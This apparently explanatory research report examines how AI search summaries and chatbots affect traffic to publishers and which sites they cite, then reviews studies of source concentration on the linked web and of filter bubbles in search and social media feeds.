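Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. The participants made more than 68,000 Google searches in March 2025, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

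| What people did | With a summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked on ordinary results about half as often when Google showed a summary, and they almost never clicked on the summary's sources. But Google doesn't add summaries at random, and someone who asks what year a film came out may be less likely to click with or without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click figures, says that observational data like these can't establish a cause.

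*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38% in this experiment and increased searches without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with the summaries than without them. This is the best evidence that the summaries reduce visits to websites, although it covers only two weeks and people's habits may take longer to settle.

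Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) gives a higher figure, but only for the page that ranks first. Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, compared click rates for 300,000 search terms in December 2023, before AI Overviews, with those in December 2025. Other changes during those two years could have affected the result. UCLA Anderson Review cites another firm, Seer Interactive, which found that clicks on unpaid results fell by 41% in a year even for searches without an AI summary, a drop nobody has explained.

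Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the publishers' losses come from summaries. If the whole gap between 15% and 8% were due to summaries, and they appeared on 18% of searches, total clicks would have fallen by only about 8%, much less than a third. But Google adds summaries mainly to questions, and one estimate puts them on 58% of those. On the same assumptions, a site that people find only by asking questions would lose about 27% of its clicks from Google. This fits the Reuters Institute's observation that publishers of weather, television guides and horoscopes were more likely to have lost traffic. It also suggests that summaries explain much of the loss at some sites and little at others.

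*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* examined how AI summaries affect Wikipedia, one of the sites they cite most. Earlier work had found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, but this study found no such benefit for Wikipedia. Reddit seldom ranked near the top of ordinary results, so citations in summaries brought it new attention, whereas Wikipedia already ranked near the top and had more search traffic to lose.

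### Zero-click searches

A zero-click search is one that ends without a click on any result. Since 2019, SparkToro, an audience research software company, has published estimates of how common these searches are. Its *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) estimates that 68.0% of Google searches in the United States were zero-click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.5% in 2024.

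In 32% of all searches, the person clicked at least once. In another 29%, they typed a new search without clicking, perhaps because the first one had failed, and in the remaining 39% they stopped.

SparkToro's co-founder, Rand Fishkin, attributes most of the recent rise in the zero-click rate to AI Overviews. But the rate was already about 45% in 2016 and 49% in 2019, before AI Overviews existed. Google had been showing weather forecasts, sports scores and definitions on its results page for years. AI Mode can't have contributed much to the rise, since only 0.34% of the searches in the 2026 data led to it.

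The trend is also less certain because SparkToro's data came from three different groups of users: Jumpshot's panel for 2016 and 2019, Datos's for 2024 and Similarweb's for 2026. Fishkin calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". He was also about to publish a book, *Zero Click Marketing*, so he stood to gain from a high figure. However, the 2026 figure may understate the share of searches without a click, because it leaves out searches in Google's own mobile app, where SparkToro thinks clicks are even rarer.

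Reports disagree about how many clicks reach the open web, which here means websites that Google doesn't own. Search Engine Roundtable gave 276 for every 1,000 American searches, based on SparkToro's first chart, while Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* gave 232. SparkToro's later table of six countries puts it at 231, and the arithmetic supports the lower figure:

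- 1,000 searches × 32.0% with a click = 320
- 320 × 72.3% of clicks going to the open web = 231

The correct figure for clicks that leave Google is 231, not 276, because 27% of clicks in the same data go to Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps. A figure of 276 would require about 86% of clicks to leave Google. About 20 of the 231 clicks are on advertisements, so ordinary results get about 211. SparkToro says its count is slightly too low because some people click on more than one result.

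Datos figures from a different panel are much higher. Search Engine Journal reported that 40% of American searches in June 2026 sent a click to the open web, or 400 per 1,000 instead of 231, and described this as a record low. SparkToro's 2024 figure of 360 also came from Datos, so it must have counted something different if 400 is a record low. The gap between the two panels in 2026 is larger than the fall SparkToro found over two years, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

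### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is sending fewer people to websites. In August 2025, its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks were "relatively stable" and that reports of a decline used flawed methods. She has also argued that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where people open a page, find one fact and leave.

SparkToro measures clicks per search, while Reid was talking about total clicks, so both could be right if people search more. The share of searches with a click fell from about 41.5% to 32%, so Google would need about 30% more searches to produce the same number of clicks. As Search Engine Journal points out, only Google can check this, and it has published no data to support either claim.

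Total clicks could also hold steady while publishers lose 40% of theirs, if Google sends people to other kinds of sites instead. Google's reply therefore doesn't contradict Chartbeat's figures. The reply is more than a year old, and Chartbeat recorded the steepest fall between July 2025 and July 2026.

The point about bounce clicks has some merit. If someone wants only the boiling point of a liquid, a summary saves them time, and the website loses a reader who would have left in ten seconds. But the website would still have shown that reader an advertisement, and a few such readers would have stayed.

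### Are people losing interest in news?

Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems. The number of people going directly to news sites or searching for them by name has been falling for some time, and the reasons lie partly with the audience. The Digital News Report's surveys also show use of news sites and apps declining since 2020.

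Loss of interest in news probably explains much of the long decline, but not the sudden drop since the middle of 2025. If people had become less interested in news, they would have visited home pages less often too, but direct visits grew as the declines in traffic from Google Search and Discover got steeper, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. Loss of interest in news also can't explain why horoscopes and television guides lost so much traffic.

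### What chatbots take and send back

Some people now ask a chatbot instead of Google. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla, Lam and colleagues tracked the desktop browsing of over a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. They compared 2,041 people who had started using a chatbot every week with people who would start later.

The chatbot users searched as much as before for about five months, then began to search less, and their searches eventually fell by 21.7%. They asked search engines far fewer questions beginning with words like "how" and "why", but kept typing the names of sites they wanted to visit. The researchers think people needed those months to learn which questions a chatbot answers well.

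The effect on websites depended on their size. Visits to the 500 most popular sites didn't fall significantly, but chatbot users' activity fell by 41.8% on about 4.5 million small sites that together made up a quarter of all traffic. These users chose to adopt chatbots early, so others may behave differently. The chatbots of 2023 were also much worse than today's, and better ones would probably replace more searches.

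Chatbots send few of these people back. ChatGPT supplied 0.02% of publishers' referrals in late 2025, and Perplexity, an AI search service, supplied a tenth of that. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year, but chatbots together still accounted for less than 1%. Some visits from chatbot apps may arrive without a referrer and so not be counted as chatbot traffic. Page views without a referrer, which also come from e-mails, messages and other apps, rose from about 7% of the total in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Even if chatbots caused that entire rise, they would have added only about three percentage points, while search lost nine in North America.

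### Which sites AI answers cite

AI answers could still help lesser-known sites if they cited a wider range of sources than ordinary search results list. Researchers often measure how evenly citations are spread with the Gini index, which is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them.

AI search answers give readers fewer links to follow. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias* found that AI search engines cited 4.3 pages per response on average, while traditional ones returned 10.3. Across all responses, however, the AI engines had lower Gini scores, so the study concluded that they spread their citations slightly more evenly. These scores exclude sites that were never cited, so they don't show whether the AI engines cited more sites overall.

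AI answers also draw on different pages from ordinary search results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews were among the top ten ordinary results for the same search, and fewer than 60% were in the top hundred. The overviews cited obscure sites slightly more often, with about 15% of their cited sites outside the million most visited, compared with 11% for ordinary results. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found little overlap between the sites that several AI systems cited and those in Google's top ten.

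The same well-known sites still appear across many queries. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the hundred sites that ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search each used most. AI Overviews shared 68 of them with ordinary results, while ChatGPT's search shared only about a quarter with either. Wikipedia came first in all three, but it appeared for 81% of queries in ordinary results, 49% in ChatGPT's search and 28% in AI Overviews.

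Chatbots still cite some sites far more than others. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most cited sites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Microsoft Copilot's. Most of the other sites received one or two citations. A wider range of sources isn't always better, since a few of the cited sites appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated text, including one with 62 cited pages.

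AI engines rarely cite the same pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) collected 528 pages that four engines cited on one day in June 2026, and 509 of them appeared in only one engine. Someone who asks the same question in two engines will usually see different sources. This makes it harder for any one site to dominate, but a site also can't count on being visible in all of them.

Baidu, China's largest search engine, is an exception to the fairly even spread. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Baidu's AI answers had a Gini index of 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google's answers in Chinese and 0.462 for its answers in English. One site received 27% of Baidu's citations, while the top site in Google's answers received about 6%. Language alone can't explain the difference, because both companies answered in Chinese. The company that builds the system has a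 lot of influence over how concentrated its sources are.

For website owners, though, a citation is worth much less than a visit. People clicked on a cited source in only 1% of the searches with summaries that Pew recorded. Clicks are also much more concentrated than citations. In *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, Jarboe (2026) reports Similarweb data in which 95% of the clicks leaving ChatGPT went to a handful of sites.

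### What publishers stop making

A website funded by advertising earns money each time someone views a page. When fewer people visit, it can cut costs, find another source of income or close.

Business Insider is an example of how losing search traffic leads to fewer people writing. Its visits from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't have caused the whole drop in traffic, because Google launched them only in the last of those three years.

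Smaller sites have less to cut when traffic falls. The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after AI Overviews appeared. UCLA Anderson Review also cites a Bloomberg report that at least three of the businesses Google invited to an event for website creators in October 2024 have since shut down.

Some publishers have avoided these losses. USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis told investors that their traffic had grown slightly, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. People Inc., which publishes many lifestyle magazines, said falling search traffic had hurt its digital advertising revenue but that it expected to make up for this partly by licensing its articles to AI companies.

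Lost visits also change what the remaining staff work on. The 280 media leaders in the Reuters Institute survey expected their search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years. They planned to focus on original investigations and reporting from the scene, and gave the lowest priority to practical advice, general news and articles that stay useful for years. This makes sense for them, since a summary can replace a guide to fixing a wheel more easily than it can replace an investigation. But AI answers to practical questions depend on people continuing to write such guides, and publishers now have less reason to pay for them.

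Many publishers are moving their work to the feeds instead. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that far more of the media leaders planned to put extra effort into YouTube, TikTok and Instagram than planned to cut back, and that three-quarters wanted their journalists to behave more like online creators. An article that once drew readers to a newspaper's website may now become a video they watch without leaving TikTok.

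## How diverse was the linked web?

When publishers move their work from websites to TikTok and YouTube, people may see a narrower range of material. Whether they do depends partly on how wide the range was when people mostly used links and search. Most of the research on that period dates from 1999 to 2009, and it describes a web on which a few sites got most of the links and probably most of the readers.

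### What counts as diversity

Diversity can mean a variety of sources, topics or viewpoints, and these don't always go together. Someone who follows an election in five newspapers has five sources but one topic, and if all five papers support the same candidate, perhaps only one viewpoint.

Researchers also distinguish between individual diversity, the variety of sources, topics or viewpoints one person sees, and aggregate concentration, how far a whole population's attention gathers on a few items or sources. They can measure both with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If someone spends 50% of their reading time on one site, 30% on a second and 20% on a third, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. It is 1 when one site gets everything and approaches 0 when many sites each get a tiny share.

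Imagine ten people and ten websites:

| What they read | Index for each person | Index for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone divides their time equally among all ten sites | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Everyone reads only one site, and each picks a different one | 1 | 0.1 |
| Everyone reads only one site, and all pick the same one | 1 | 1 |

Total traffic figures are identical for the first two groups, although each person in the second group sees a tenth as many sources.

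The Gini coefficient, which researchers also use for the citations in AI answers, measures only how unequal the shares are. Three sites with equal shares have a Gini coefficient of 0 but a Herfindahl index of 0.33, because the Herfindahl index also depends on the number of sites.

Anyone could publish a page on the linked web, so an enormous variety was available, but many pages had hardly any readers. The political scientist Matthew Hindman told the Shorenstein Center (2010) that there is "a difference between speaking in politics and being heard in politics".

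### The bow tie

In May 1999, the search engine AltaVista had a collection of 203 million pages with about 1.5 billion links between them. In *Graph structure in the web* (2000), Broder, Kumar and colleagues used this collection to map which pages a reader could reach from which others by clicking. Their map became known as the bow tie, with a core as the knot and a large group of pages on either side.

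| Region | Pages | How it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 56 million | A reader can get from any page to any other |
| In | 43 million | Links lead to the core, but none lead back |
| Out | 43 million | Links lead here from the core, but none lead back |
| Tendrils | 44 million | Attached to the other regions, with no route to or from the core |
| Disconnected | 17 million | No links to or from the rest |

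A reader could follow links from the first page to the second in only about 24% of randomly chosen pairs. The first page almost always had to be in the core or In, and the second in the core or Out. Each of these combinations held about 49% of pages, and 0.49 × 0.49 is about 0.24. Where a route existed, the shortest one took about 16 clicks on average, but people in the 1994 browsing study rarely went more than two layers deep before turning back.

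Much of this was due to links being one-way. If readers could also have followed links backwards, as Ted Nelson wanted for Xanadu, more than 80% of pairs would have had a route, with an average length of about seven clicks.

The map makes the web look more fragmented than it was for readers, who could type an address or use a search engine. Fragmentation was a bigger problem for new sites. Broder and colleagues suggest that the In region included sites that people had not yet discovered and linked to. AltaVista found pages largely by following links, so its collection probably left out many pages that were even harder to reach.

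Broder and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they removed every link to a page with five or more incoming links. Those pages must have included all the well-known ones, yet 59 million pages were still connected to each other, ignoring the direction of links. Obscure pages linked to each other often enough to keep a large part of the web connected without any famous sites.

### Why a few pages got most of the links

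Pages in AltaVista's collection had about seven incoming links on average, but the links were spread very unevenly. The share of pages with i incoming links was proportional to 1/i^2.1, a pattern called a power law, so pages with 10 links were about 126 times as common as pages with 100. If page authors had placed the same links at random, almost certainly no page would have had as many as 50.

In 1999, the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, proposed an explanation called preferential attachment. Their model builds a network as follows:

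1. Start with a few pages.
2. Add new pages one at a time, each with a fixed number of links to existing pages.
3. Choose the target of each link at random, but make a page's chances proportional to the number of links it already has.

Suppose page A has links with B, C and D, which have no other links. The model ignores the direction of links and counts each one for both pages it joins, so A has three and the others have one each, six in total. A new page, E, makes one link. It has a 3/6 chance of choosing A and a 1/6 chance of choosing each of the others. If it chooses A, A has four out of eight. The next page again has a 1/2 chance of choosing A, but its chance of choosing B has fallen from 1/6 to 1/8. A's lead over B tends to grow, even though nobody has compared the two pages.

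Early pages have a large advantage in this model. A page's expected number of links is proportional to the square root of t/s, where t is the current step and s is the step when the page arrived. At step one million, a page that arrived at step 100 has on average ten times as many links as one that arrived at step 10,000.

Barabási and Albert also tested their model without its preference for popular pages and, separately, without growth. When new pages were linked to existing ones regardless of popularity, pages with very many links practically disappeared. When the number of pages stayed fixed but links kept being added, every page eventually had a link with every other. The model needed both preference and growth to produce a lasting power law.

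The preferential attachment model leaves out differences in quality between pages. Google arrived three years after AltaVista and overtook it, which would be unlikely if age were all that mattered. The basic model also produces fewer very heavily linked pages than the real web had, because the exponent of its link distribution is 3 rather than 2.1. A skewed network does not prove that preferential attachment produced it, since a few pages could also get most of the links by being much more useful than the rest. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), people often treat such a network as evidence of preferential attachment, an idea that had forerunners. The model does show that extreme inequality can arise without search engines, recommenders or anyone intending it.

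### The most popular blogs

Links to blogs were also concentrated on a few sites, though blogs were expected to be an exception because they were cheap to start and bloggers linked to each other generously. *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* (Shirky, 2003) examined the links to 433 blogs. The top two received 5% of the links, the top twelve received 20%, and the top fifty received half. The mean number of incoming links was 31 and the median was 15.

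Shirky, a writer on internet culture, argued that free choice was enough to make a few blogs far more popular than the rest. If Alice's choice of favourite blogs makes Bob even slightly more likely to choose the same ones, and both influence Carmen, a few blogs will be far ahead after a thousand people have chosen. The result is the same whether people copy each other because the writing is good or because they want to read what their friends read.

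Shirky considered the inequality "mostly fair". Anyone could start a blog for free, popular bloggers would lose their readers if they stopped writing, and they had become popular because hundreds of other people chose to link to them. But he expected good new blogs to have a harder time finding readers every year.

According to the blog post *Reminder* (2010), blog links didn't follow a power law, at least as of 2004, so the title of Shirky's essay overstates its case. *Reminder* concedes that Shirky's broader argument may need only a very uneven distribution, and the links were certainly uneven.

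Links to blogs were still less concentrated than search or online video is today. Shirky's figures imply a Herfindahl index of roughly 0.007, compared with 0.002 if all 433 blogs had received equal numbers of links. Someone who read only the top fifty could choose among fifty separately run blogs, and no single owner could change what all of them published.

### Hindman on political attention

Hindman studied political websites more systematically. He and two co-authors took lists of sites from search engines and used software to follow links from each site, three layers deep, collecting about three million pages. According to *Power Laws, Political Websites, and Inequality* (2003), a blog post about the resulting paper, the top 20 sites on each political issue received most of the links, while the median site received only one. The researchers called this "Googlearchy", meaning rule by the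 most heavily linked.

Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) extended the argument from links to readers, using traffic data from the company Hitwise. Political sites received about 0.1% of all web visits and news sites 2.9%, according to a review of the same title. Over a quarter of the visits to political sites came from search engines. Blogs had a tiny share of traffic, and most of their readers went to a handful written by highly educated professionals.

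The news market was also more concentrated online than in print. Hindman found that major newspapers such as The New York Times and The Washington Post had about 2.5 times as large a share of the market online as in print, according to The New Atlantis (2009). The top ten news outlets also controlled more of the market online.

Some people may have read more sources even as readership overall became more concentrated. A person in Ohio who used to read only the local paper and then added The New York Times had more sources. But when millions of people in different cities did the same, the Times' share of all reading went up. Traffic totals can't show how often this happened.

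Hindman also concluded that "link structure is an effective proxy for audience share", as quoted in *The Myth of Digital Democracy, by Matthew Hindman* (2010). But Broder and colleagues had warned that there was no evidence of any fundamental relationship between links and browsing, and Meiss later found very little agreement between PageRank and traffic across about a million sites.

Hindman may still be right about the leading sites on a single subject. In early 2005, eight of the ten most linked-to political blogs on Technorati, a blog search engine, were also among the ten most visited according to SiteMeter, a traffic counter. Links therefore seem to have been a good guide to which political blogs had the most readers, but a poor guide to whether an obscure cookery site had more readers than an obscure chess site.

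### Whom political blogs linked to

The best-known study of whether links exposed people to opposing views is *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election* (Adamic and Glance, 2005). In February 2005, Adamic and Glance recorded the links on the front pages of 1,494 American political blogs, 759 liberal and 735 conservative. About 91% of the links went to blogs on the same political side. If bloggers had ignored politics when choosing whom to link to, the figure would have been about half.

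Most of these were probably blogroll links, which often went out of date. One blog still had 39 links although its author had retired months earlier. Adamic and Glance therefore also examined the links in posts that 40 leading blogs, 20 from each side, published in the two months before the election.

| Links in posts | To liberal blogs | To conservative blogs |
|---|---|---|
| From liberal blogs | 1,511 | 247 |
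| From conservative blogs | 312 | 2,110 |

Adamic and Glance put the share of post links that crossed sides at 15%, but 559 of 4,180 links is about 13%. By either figure, bloggers linked to the other side slightly more often in posts than on their front pages.

Even these few links didn't necessarily give readers a fair account of the other side's views, because bloggers on both sides spent much of their time criticising opponents. Conservatives made 59% of the mentions of John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, and liberals made 53% of the mentions of George W. Bush. But a reader who clicked on a link in an angry post could at least read what the opponent had written and judge whether the criticism was deserved.

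The two sides also shared some sources. The leading blogs linked to news articles about once every two posts, more often than they linked to each other. Fox News and the National Review got most of their links from conservatives, and Salon got most of its links from liberals, but both sides linked fairly evenly to several of the most popular news sites. An article about forged CBS documents and a Time poll appeared among the five most cited articles on each side. A blog reader in 2004 might therefore have read the same article as someone on the other side, but with a different blogger's opinion of it.

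These results cover only part of the linked web. Adamic and Glance left out independent and moderate blogs, and only 9% of American internet users said they read political blogs frequently or sometimes during the campaign. The study also measured what bloggers linked to, and some readers may have visited blogs on both sides without following a link between them. But blogrolls were one of the main ways of finding new blogs, and political blogrolls mostly led to blogs on the same side.

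### Did search engines make it worse?

Hindman worried, plausibly, that search engines would create a vicious cycle. A page with many links would rank high, so more people would find it, some of them would link to it, and it would rank even higher. A new page would never rank high enough for people to find it and link to it.

Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, calculated how strong this effect should be. If people only followed links at random, a page with ten times as many links would get about ten times as many visits. Pages with more links also rank higher in search results, and people mostly click on the first few. Fortunato and colleagues used data on both patterns to predict that, if people only used search engines, ten times as many links would bring about sixty times as many visits.

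They then compared these predictions with the traffic of 28,164 websites, using link counts from Yahoo! and visits recorded by the traffic measurement company Alexa's browser toolbar. Both predictions were wrong. Visits rose more slowly than links, so sites with few links got more visitors than even the link-following model predicted.

Their explanation was that people search for specific things. A search engine combines a page's link score with how well its text matches the query, so most pages don't compete in a given search. The sixty-fold prediction assumes that they all do. The retired mechanic's page might rank ten-millionth on the web overall, but if only forty pages explain how to straighten a bent wheel, it could rank third among them and get plenty of visitors. When Fortunato and colleagues simulated 4.5 million searches with realistic numbers of matching pages, the results closely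 followed the real traffic.

The study has two weaknesses. Its traffic figures include all visits, not just those from search engines, so it inferred the effect of search from a model. It also compared search with clicking links at random, whereas real people kept returning to a few popular sites, so it may understate how much search helped small sites.

Hindman's findings and those of Fortunato and colleagues can both be right. A search for "abortion" probably returned the most heavily linked sites on the subject, while a search for a county's rules on keeping hens did not. In both cases, popular sites still received far more visitors than obscure ones.

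Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes argue in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* that link-based search also turned links into a commodity. If so, some of the inequality in later link counts reflects who could pay for links rather than readers' free choices.

Twelve years later, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) returned to the question using 2.4 billion clicks by users of Yahoo!'s toolbar between July 2014 and March 2015. By then, visits rose in proportion to a site's PageRank. In the overall figures, small sites had lost the advantage they had in 2006, but the vicious cycle had not appeared either. The researchers suggest that growing use of social media may be one reason, along with mobile browsing and changes in who was online.

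They also compared where people went from different starting points, using equal numbers of clicks for each person. Clicks from search engines led to the widest range of sites and were the least biased towards popular ones. Clicks from social media led to a narrower range, and clicks from e-mail to one narrower still. Facebook was less biased than most other social platforms but more biased than search. For visits to news sites, most of these differences nearly vanished, because people went to popular outlets wherever they started.

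This is the closest thing here to a comparison of links with feeds, but it counts only clicks that left Facebook for another website and misses everything people read or watched inside the feed. To represent link-following, Nikolov and colleagues simulated a surfer who chose popular links more often than others and jumped somewhere else 15% of the time. This surfer reached a wider range of sites than people did from any of the platforms. But if those jumps were random, as they are in PageRank, the surfer would land on obscure sites that a real person would never think of visiting. A person who navigated only by links would probably have seen less variety than the surfer did.

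### Concentration since 2005

The longest record of links that people shared is in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, by McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2021). They counted links to outside websites in six billion Reddit comments from December 2005 to 2019, and in almost twelve billion tweets, a 1% sample of Twitter from 2011 to 2019.

| Share of links going to the ten most popular domains | First year | 2019 |
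|---|---|---|
| Reddit (from 2006) | about 35% | about 60% |
| Twitter (from 2011) | about 50% | about 70% |

Reddit's Herfindahl index must have been at least 0.012 in 2006 and 0.036 in 2019, even if the ten domains had equal shares. Concentration did not rise steadily everywhere, and on Twitter it fell for a while around 2014.

Links between websites also became more concentrated, though McCarthy and colleagues' data cover only 2017 to 2020. By 2020, the top million domains held almost half of all PageRank in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and the top thousand held roughly a quarter. Because of this concentration, moving people from feeds back to links in 2020 would not have restored the distribution of 2006.

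New sites seemed to be struggling as well. Just under 40% of the domains that first appeared on Reddit in 2006 were still receiving links about five years later, compared with just over 3% of those that first appeared in 2015. McCarthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fiercer competition, but part of the drop may have occurred because Reddit's users linked to many more small sites as it grew. A local club's page that one person mentioned once would count as a site that failed to survive.

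A larger problem is that one domain can host many sources. Suppose a hundred film-makers each have their own website and get 1% of the links. The Herfindahl index is 0.01. If they all move to YouTube and keep the same viewers, the index rises to 1. Everyone still sees the same films, but one company now controls how people find them. The domain figures are therefore good evidence of growing dependence on a few companies, but weak evidence that people see fewer sources.

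These figures are also counts of posted links, which others may not have clicked. More recent data on visits show a similar pattern among publishers. Chartbeat found that by early 2026, the smallest publishers had lost the largest share of their search traffic.

### What a direct comparison would take

The evidence shows that attention was already unevenly spread before feeds, and that links didn't regularly introduce people to opposing views. Attention seems to have shifted towards fewer companies while feeds were spreading, but feeds can't be shown to have caused the shift, because smartphones, online shopping and free video hosting spread over the same years. There is very little evidence about how diverse each person's browsing was before feeds, since most of the early studies counted links or total visits instead of following particular people.

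To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to navigate by links or by feeds, then record everything they saw for several months. Recruiting participants would be the easy part, because thousands of people have already let researchers log their browsing.

Recreating the linked web would be much harder. A blog reader in 2004 relied on lists of links that thousands of other bloggers maintained, partly in the hope of getting links in return. Someone who gives up feeds in 2026 gets today's web, and many of those bloggers have since stopped writing or moved to platforms. A fair test would require whole communities of writers and readers to switch together and have time to build new sites. Researchers would also need to know what people who kept using feeds saw in them. Platforms hold the most complete records of that, and they have little reason to help test whether people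 are better off elsewhere. These obstacles help explain why field experiments on recommenders usually compare two ways of ordering a platform's items and leave out links.

Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment with a few thousand volunteers. They would give half of them a start page with a search box and hand-picked links on subjects they care about, block their feeds, and leave the other half alone. If the first group's Herfindahl index fell from 0.20 to 0.10 while the other group's stayed at 0.20, links and search would have doubled the effective number of sources each person used. But a result from the web of 2026 might not hold for the web of 2004, which had different pages and different people writing the links.

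## Do ranked feeds narrow what one person sees?

Around 2010, the liberal activist Eli Pariser noticed that posts from conservative friends were disappearing from Facebook's feed. Pariser had befriended them partly to learn their views, but had clicked more often on links from liberal friends, and Facebook's software had responded to those clicks. *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser's book, argued that software was filtering everyone's search results and feeds this way, and that most people didn't know.

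The filter-bubble hypothesis is that personalisation isolates people from information and views unlike those they already favour. It combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Software shows different people different things | People in the same situation get nearly identical results |
| Each person sees a narrower range than they otherwise would | The same person sees as many sources and viewpoints with ranking as without it |
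| Ranking mostly removes things the person would disagree with | Ranking removes agreeable and disagreeable items equally |
| The software is responsible, not the person | People choose a narrower range than the software offers them |
| The narrowing changes what people believe | A different feed leaves their opinions as they were |

Ranked feeds clearly differ from person to person. It is harder to test whether they narrow what one person sees, because the answer depends on what the feed is compared with. A ranked feed might be narrower than a chronological feed from the same accounts but wider than what the same person would read without any feed.

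People often confuse filter bubbles with echo chambers, where like-minded people mostly exchange material they agree with. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* uses "filter bubble" more specifically for the supposed effects of ranking and recommendation. Someone can be in an echo chamber without any software, by choosing friends and newspapers that share their politics.

### Browsing records

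Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined the browsing of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Articles reached through social media and search engines were associated with greater political distance between readers, but also with more reading from the side each person liked less.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose two people read only a centrist newspaper, and score left-wing articles as −1, centrist ones as 0 and right-wing ones as +1. Both readers average 0. They then start finding articles through Facebook, and one reads seven from the left and three from the right, while the other does the reverse. Their averages have moved apart, to −0.4 and +0.4, but each now reads three articles from the other side, up from none.

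Most of the news reading in the study came from people going straight to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were usually mainstream. Social media and search therefore couldn't have narrowed or broadened most people's reading much.

Scharkow and colleagues (2020) used two sets of German browsing records to compare people with themselves at different times. When people used social networks, search engines and web portals more than usual, they visited more news sites and a wider variety of them. This is better evidence than a comparison between different people, because people who use Facebook a lot may be more interested in news to begin with. However, a big news event could still send someone to Facebook and to several newspapers on the same day.

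Fletcher and Nielsen (2018) studied incidental exposure, which means coming across news while doing something else. They surveyed people in Italy, Australia, Britain and the United States, and found that those who used social media for reasons other than news still used more online news sources than people who didn't use social media at all. The difference was largest among young people and those with little interest in news. However, surveys are a weak way to measure this. According to *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, people overstate how much news they read and struggle to remember what they read online, especially when they reached it through social media or a search engine.

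All three studies suggest that platforms led people to more news sources. They don't show that ranking was the cause, because a chronological feed full of friends' links might have done the same or better. Browsing records also leave out what people see without leaving the platform. If a feed showed someone twenty headlines from one side and one from the other, and the person clicked on one of each, the record would look balanced.

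### What Google showed and what people chose

To find out whether the software or the user does the narrowing, researchers need to record both what the software offered and what the person picked. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, did this with a browser extension that saved each page of Google results as it appeared on volunteers' screens, for 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 in 2020.

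They scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. They then measured the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| News that people | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| saw in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

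For scale, the distance between Fox News and Breitbart is 0.134. Google's results for the two sides were much more alike than the news each side went on to read. The small differences in the results came largely from people's search terms and from characteristics such as age.

This is good evidence against a filter bubble in Google Search. But the bottom row of the table covers all the news sites people visited, including those they reached through Facebook or Twitter, so some of the gap may come from feeds rather than free choice. Unlike a feed, a search also starts with words the user chose. And results can be similar for everyone without being varied. *Novelty in News Search* reviews evidence that search engines can increase the variety of news sources people use, but also that their results draw heavily on a few outlets.

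### How like-minded is a Facebook feed?

In 2015, Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic published the first large study of what the site's feed showed people, covering about ten million American users. They compared the news stories that people's friends shared, the ones that appeared in the feed, and the ones that people clicked. Ranking reduced stories from the other political side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited what they saw more than ranking did.

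The main criticism was that the sample included only people who had described themselves as liberal or conservative on their profiles. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes these people as a small minority of active American users. They may have more one-sided friends than other users, or click differently. Choice and ranking are also not fully separate, because the ranking adjusts to what people click.

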